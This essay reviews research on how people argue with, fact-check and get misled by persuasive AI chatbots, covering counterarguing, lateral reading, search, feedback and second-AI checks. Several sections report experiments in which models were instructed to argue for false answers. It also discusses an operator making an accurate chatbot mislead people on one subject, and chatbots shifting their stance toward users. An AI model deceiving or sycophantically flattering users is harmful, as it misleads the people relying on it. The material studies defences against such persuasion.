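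### People argue less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. In both cases, a language model instructed to argue for the opposite view wrote the replies, so the two groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

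People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and moved further towards its position. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and make less effort when they expect to fail.

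Three variations support this explanation. People who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage over the supposed human. The same happened when people had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage also shrank when people received a message they couldn't answer. If people simply trusted AI more, that message should have been more persuasive when they thought an AI had written it. This last result is consistent with research on labels, in which calling a written policy message AI-generated didn't change its effect.

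These experiments come closest to directly testing counterarguing against AI. People could also adopt the instruction to persuade their partner as a habit. But the researchers did not randomly assign the arguing itself, and a goal of persuading someone may also make people pay more attention. The essays give the direction of the effects but not their size. Because there is no correct time to exercise, the experiments measured resistance, not discernment.

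Other studies have not found the same difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an expert. Both groups changed their beliefs by the same amount, and the logic of their arguments did not differ significantly, although people who thought they were talking to an AI used slightly simpler language. The results may differ from Tomaino's because his participants thought their human partner was an ordinary person like themselves, whereas people may expect an expert to be as hard to persuade as a machine.

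When Salvi and colleagues had people debate GPT-4, those who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more afterwards, according to Reason. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants were guessing what their opponent was, so some may have concluded that it was an AI because they found it convincing. By contrast, in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who took the AI for a human gave in more often (89% against 69%). Only nine people made that mistake, so the difference means little.

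### Objections to the debunking chatbot

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analysed the public transcripts of conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories, using statistical modelling and a close reading of what people wrote. They report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance played a central part for the people most invested in a theory.

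Some of these people argued that the chatbot was a poor judge of evidence. One said it takes anything written down as true. Another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A third was less willing than the chatbot to trust official government sources. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, the attribution of human weaknesses such as gullibility to a machine. Most earlier research looked at favourable attributions, such as expertise or empathy, which tend to increase trust.

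Objections of this kind may hold up well against a persuader that relies on facts. The chatbot can answer a claim that a particular document is forged by offering evidence that it is genuine, but more official evidence only reinforces the complaint that the chatbot believes whatever officials say. However, that complaint would apply to nearly anything the chatbot argued, true or false, and here its facts were almost all correct.

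The transcripts cannot show that objecting protected anyone. People who were certain of a theory would probably have written more objections and changed their minds less, even if the objections had no effect. Wardle and colleagues also say such chatbots might do harm by reinforcing the beliefs of resistant participants. That would fit a 2002 finding by Zakary Tormala and Petty that people who resist what they see as a strong attack on their attitude can become more certain of it.

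### What the chatbot gains from an objection

People who object also show the persuader what their opinion rests on. *When Information Affects Attitudes* reports experiments in which people described to a language model a strongly held attitude and the "focal belief" most central to it. They then read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or an unrelated text. Each argument weakened the belief it addressed, and the effects were still there a week later. Arguments against the focal belief changed the attitude more, and for longer.

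But it isn't clear that knowing a person's reasons makes a chatbot much more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive or customised AI persuasion was not clearly stronger than a single generic message. In the levers study, giving models people's opinions and reasons also added very little to their persuasiveness. So keeping quiet about one's reasons probably offers little protection, and it means giving up the benefit of rehearsing them.

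A bigger problem with arguing back is keeping up with the AI. Even the coached champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could match the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length. The debaters were trying to persuade others rather than defend their own opinions, but an ordinary person who tried to answer every claim would face the same difference in speed. It makes more sense to object only to the claim that the conclusion depends on.

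In many ordinary conversations, arguing can change what a chatbot writes if nobody has told it to defend a position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people read fixed statements about controversial topics or discussed them with a standard or personalized chatbot. Participants' opinions barely moved, while the chatbots' stance moved considerably closer to theirs. Personalization increased both shifts. However, a chatbot that agrees under pressure may not be responding to a good argument.

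Across all the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI abandoned its assigned answer in only 4% of conversations. When it disagreed with the person, it persuaded them 8% of the time if it abandoned its answer and 71% of the time if it didn't. People's objections seem to have contributed to these reversals, because an AI arguing for a false answer abandoned it in 11% of conversations with people who initially disagreed and 2.6% with people who initially agreed. An AI arguing for a true answer abandoned it only once in 1,467 conversations, so a reversal was an excellent sign that the AI's original answer was false.

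Newer models may not provide that sign. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, and the fourth used GPT-5, which did not concede in any of 702 conversations. This is partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer.

A persuader can also respond to a challenge by arguing harder. An MIT Sloan article describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who used a language model on a business case. When they questioned its suggestions, the model repeated its original answer and defended it more strongly the more they pushed. The article recommends checking a model's output outside the chat.

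### Reading laterally

In a study published in 2019, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. The historians and students often read down the page and judged it by its design, references and tone. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what other sources said about the organisation behind the site, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One task was to compare the websites of two groups of American paediatricians, a large professional association and a small group that had broken away from it. All the fact-checkers recognised the large association as more reliable, while most of the students chose the small group.

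Several studies have taught the habit to other people:

| Study | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues (2022), 499 secondary-school students | Six 50-minute lessons | Greater improvement in judging online sources than in matched classes |
| Moore and Hancock (2022), older adults | One-hour online course | Correct judgments of news rose from 64% to 85%, compared with 55% to 57% without the course |
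| Guess and colleagues (2020), Americans and Indians | Short list of tips | Discernment improved by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% in an educated Indian sample |
| Panizza and colleagues (2022), 5,387 people | Pop-up advice to read laterally | More checking, but better accuracy only when the source was unfamiliar |

Only the last two of these studies assigned people to the training at random. The older adults who signed up for the course may have been keener to learn, and they were already more accurate before it began. Guess and colleagues' tips covered much more than checking other sources, and they made no detectable difference in a third sample, from a largely rural part of northern India. Panizza and colleagues provide the clearest test of lateral reading itself, because they recorded what people looked up. In their experiments, payment for correct answers improved accuracy more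 generally, and payment and advice together worked better than either alone. People may therefore know how to check a claim but need a reason to do it.

Panizza and colleagues' result suggests that advice to read laterally is more useful for chatbot claims, which usually come without a named source. But lateral reading normally starts with an organisation to investigate. With a chatbot, the person has to find out who operates it and then search for each important claim separately.

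### When searching makes people less accurate

Looking things up can also increase belief in falsehoods. In five experiments published in 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also assessed. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than people who were not.

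In another experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Among people judging false articles, 17.6% of those who had correctly called the article false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves. Some people would have changed their answers without searching, but random changes would not obviously favour the wrong answer.

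The quality of the search results seems to explain much of this, since the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable sites. People who searched for an article's headline or web address were more likely to get such results, perhaps because these terms led them to copies of the same story. A new false claim may also spread before reliable outlets have written about it.

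Someone who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine could have the same problem, especially if the sentence repeats the wording of a misleading website. Searching with a neutral question about the subject probably works better. This is an inference, because Aslett and colleagues studied news articles, not claims from a conversation.

### Learning the right answer afterwards

Jones and colleagues gave some participants the equivalent of a perfect, immediate check by telling them the correct answer after each conversation with an AI adviser. Participants were not allowed to look anything up themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the last of five conversations, depending on whether the adviser had been right or wrong in all of the first four.

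| Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Person unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Person sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Person sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The top two rows come from separate experiments, so the people in them may have differed in other ways. The bottom two rows are a direct test of feedback because they come from a single experiment in which the researchers assigned it at random. In that experiment, people adjusted to the adviser's record only when they had feedback. Without it, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the reliable one (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

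In the experiment with confident participants, the adviser's last answer was always false. When the adviser had previously been reliable, 67% of people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, despite an average starting confidence of 95%. Feedback reduced the influence of the bad adviser by 27 percentage points and increased the influence of the good one by 29. Averaged over both kinds of adviser, people accepted the last false answer about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

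People thus learned from feedback whom to trust, but not how to recognise a false argument. Knowing whom to trust is valuable when an adviser's record predicts its next answer, as it usually does. But relying on that record is dangerous if an operator runs an accurate chatbot for months and then has it mislead people on one subject.

People learned this lesson even without a conversation. In the same experiment, some people saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint when the adviser had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to have learned from feedback how often the adviser was right and relied on its answer accordingly.

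### Why noticing an error did not lead to distrust

People without feedback noticed some of the bad adviser's errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded 53% of the people who disagreed with it, while the reliable adviser persuaded 83%. Those who talked to the bad adviser also rated it as wrong more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the reliable adviser). Yet in the last conversation they followed it just as readily.

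Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The experiment's design also made the two advisers look similar. The researchers chose two questions that each person had answered correctly and two that the person had answered incorrectly, so the adviser that was always wrong and the one that was always right each agreed with the person twice and disagreed twice.

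The persuasion rates show how little evidence this left. If people think the adviser is right whenever it agrees with them or persuades them, each successful deception hides an error and improves the adviser's apparent record. The bad adviser would then seem wrong in an average of 0.94 of the four conversations (2 × 0.47), and the good one in 0.34 (2 × 0.17). An adviser that was wrong every time would therefore appear to be right about 77% of the time, compared with 92% for one that never made a mistake.

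People are more likely to spot an unreliable adviser on subjects they know well. If 80% of their own answers are right, an always-wrong adviser will disagree with them in 80% of conversations and an always-right one in only 20%. Earlier studies, such as one by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in 2000, found that people could learn the quality of numerical advice without feedback. Even someone who doesn't know the exact year can tell that an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is unreliable. A question with two possible answers offers no such clue, and a chatbot can argue that the less plausible answer is right.

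People's explanations for an error also matter. In the first experiment, where feedback exposed every error, people rated innocent mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations for the bad adviser's false statements (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The AI had in fact been instructed to mislead. A mistake about probability is weak evidence that a chatbot will be wrong about physics, but an instruction to mislead would affect its answers on every subject. Someone who assumes that a false claim was an ordinary AI error may correct it and continue the conversation.

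### Asking a second AI

Many people will check a chatbot's claim by asking another chatbot. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the second will catch 90% of the first one's errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4% of cases, and the second will catch only 36%. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The exact correlation for everyday questions is unknown, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

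A second AI should be more useful against deliberate deception than against ignorance. The models in the advice experiments could answer the questions correctly when not instructed to argue for a false answer, so asking the same question in a new conversation without those instructions would probably have produced the correct answer. The question would need to be neutral, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may accept a claim they seem to believe.

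Experiments have had mixed results. In the trip-planning study, alerts from a separate AI led people to accept fewer manipulative suggestions. But Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported in 2024 that fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, although the model correctly identified 90% of the false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. Newer models make fewer errors, but people can still accept the errors that remain.

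People can also have a second AI argue for the other side. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), people answered questions about stories they couldn't read while two AI models argued for opposite answers, one right and one wrong. They were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without a debate. A tool also checked the models' quotations against the story, which prevented some fabricated quotations. This is good evidence that debate improves discernment, but in ordinary use people would have to find the second debater themselves, and nothing would verify its quotations.

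### When there is no answer to look up

People ask chatbots many questions whose answers they cannot check the same day. Someone who follows financial advice may wait years to learn how it turned out, and even then a loss may be due to bad luck. A job applicant who follows a chatbot's advice and gets rejected will not know whether the advice was to blame. People can still check the claims that support the advice and whether the chatbot's operator earns anything from it. They can also delay decisions that would be hard to reverse.

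A search can't settle a matter of opinion, such as whether a country should raise its minimum wage, but it can show whether past increases led to job losses, and for whom. A chatbot may have cited only the studies that favour its side, so searching for the best case against its conclusion would reveal more than verifying its claims one by one. That case may also persuade people, and they would then have to weigh the two arguments.

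No experiment described here let people leave a conversation with a persuasive AI, search freely, and then return to the question. A trial that did so should include a subject on which true facts can be arranged to support a false conclusion. It should also record how many people check anything without being asked.
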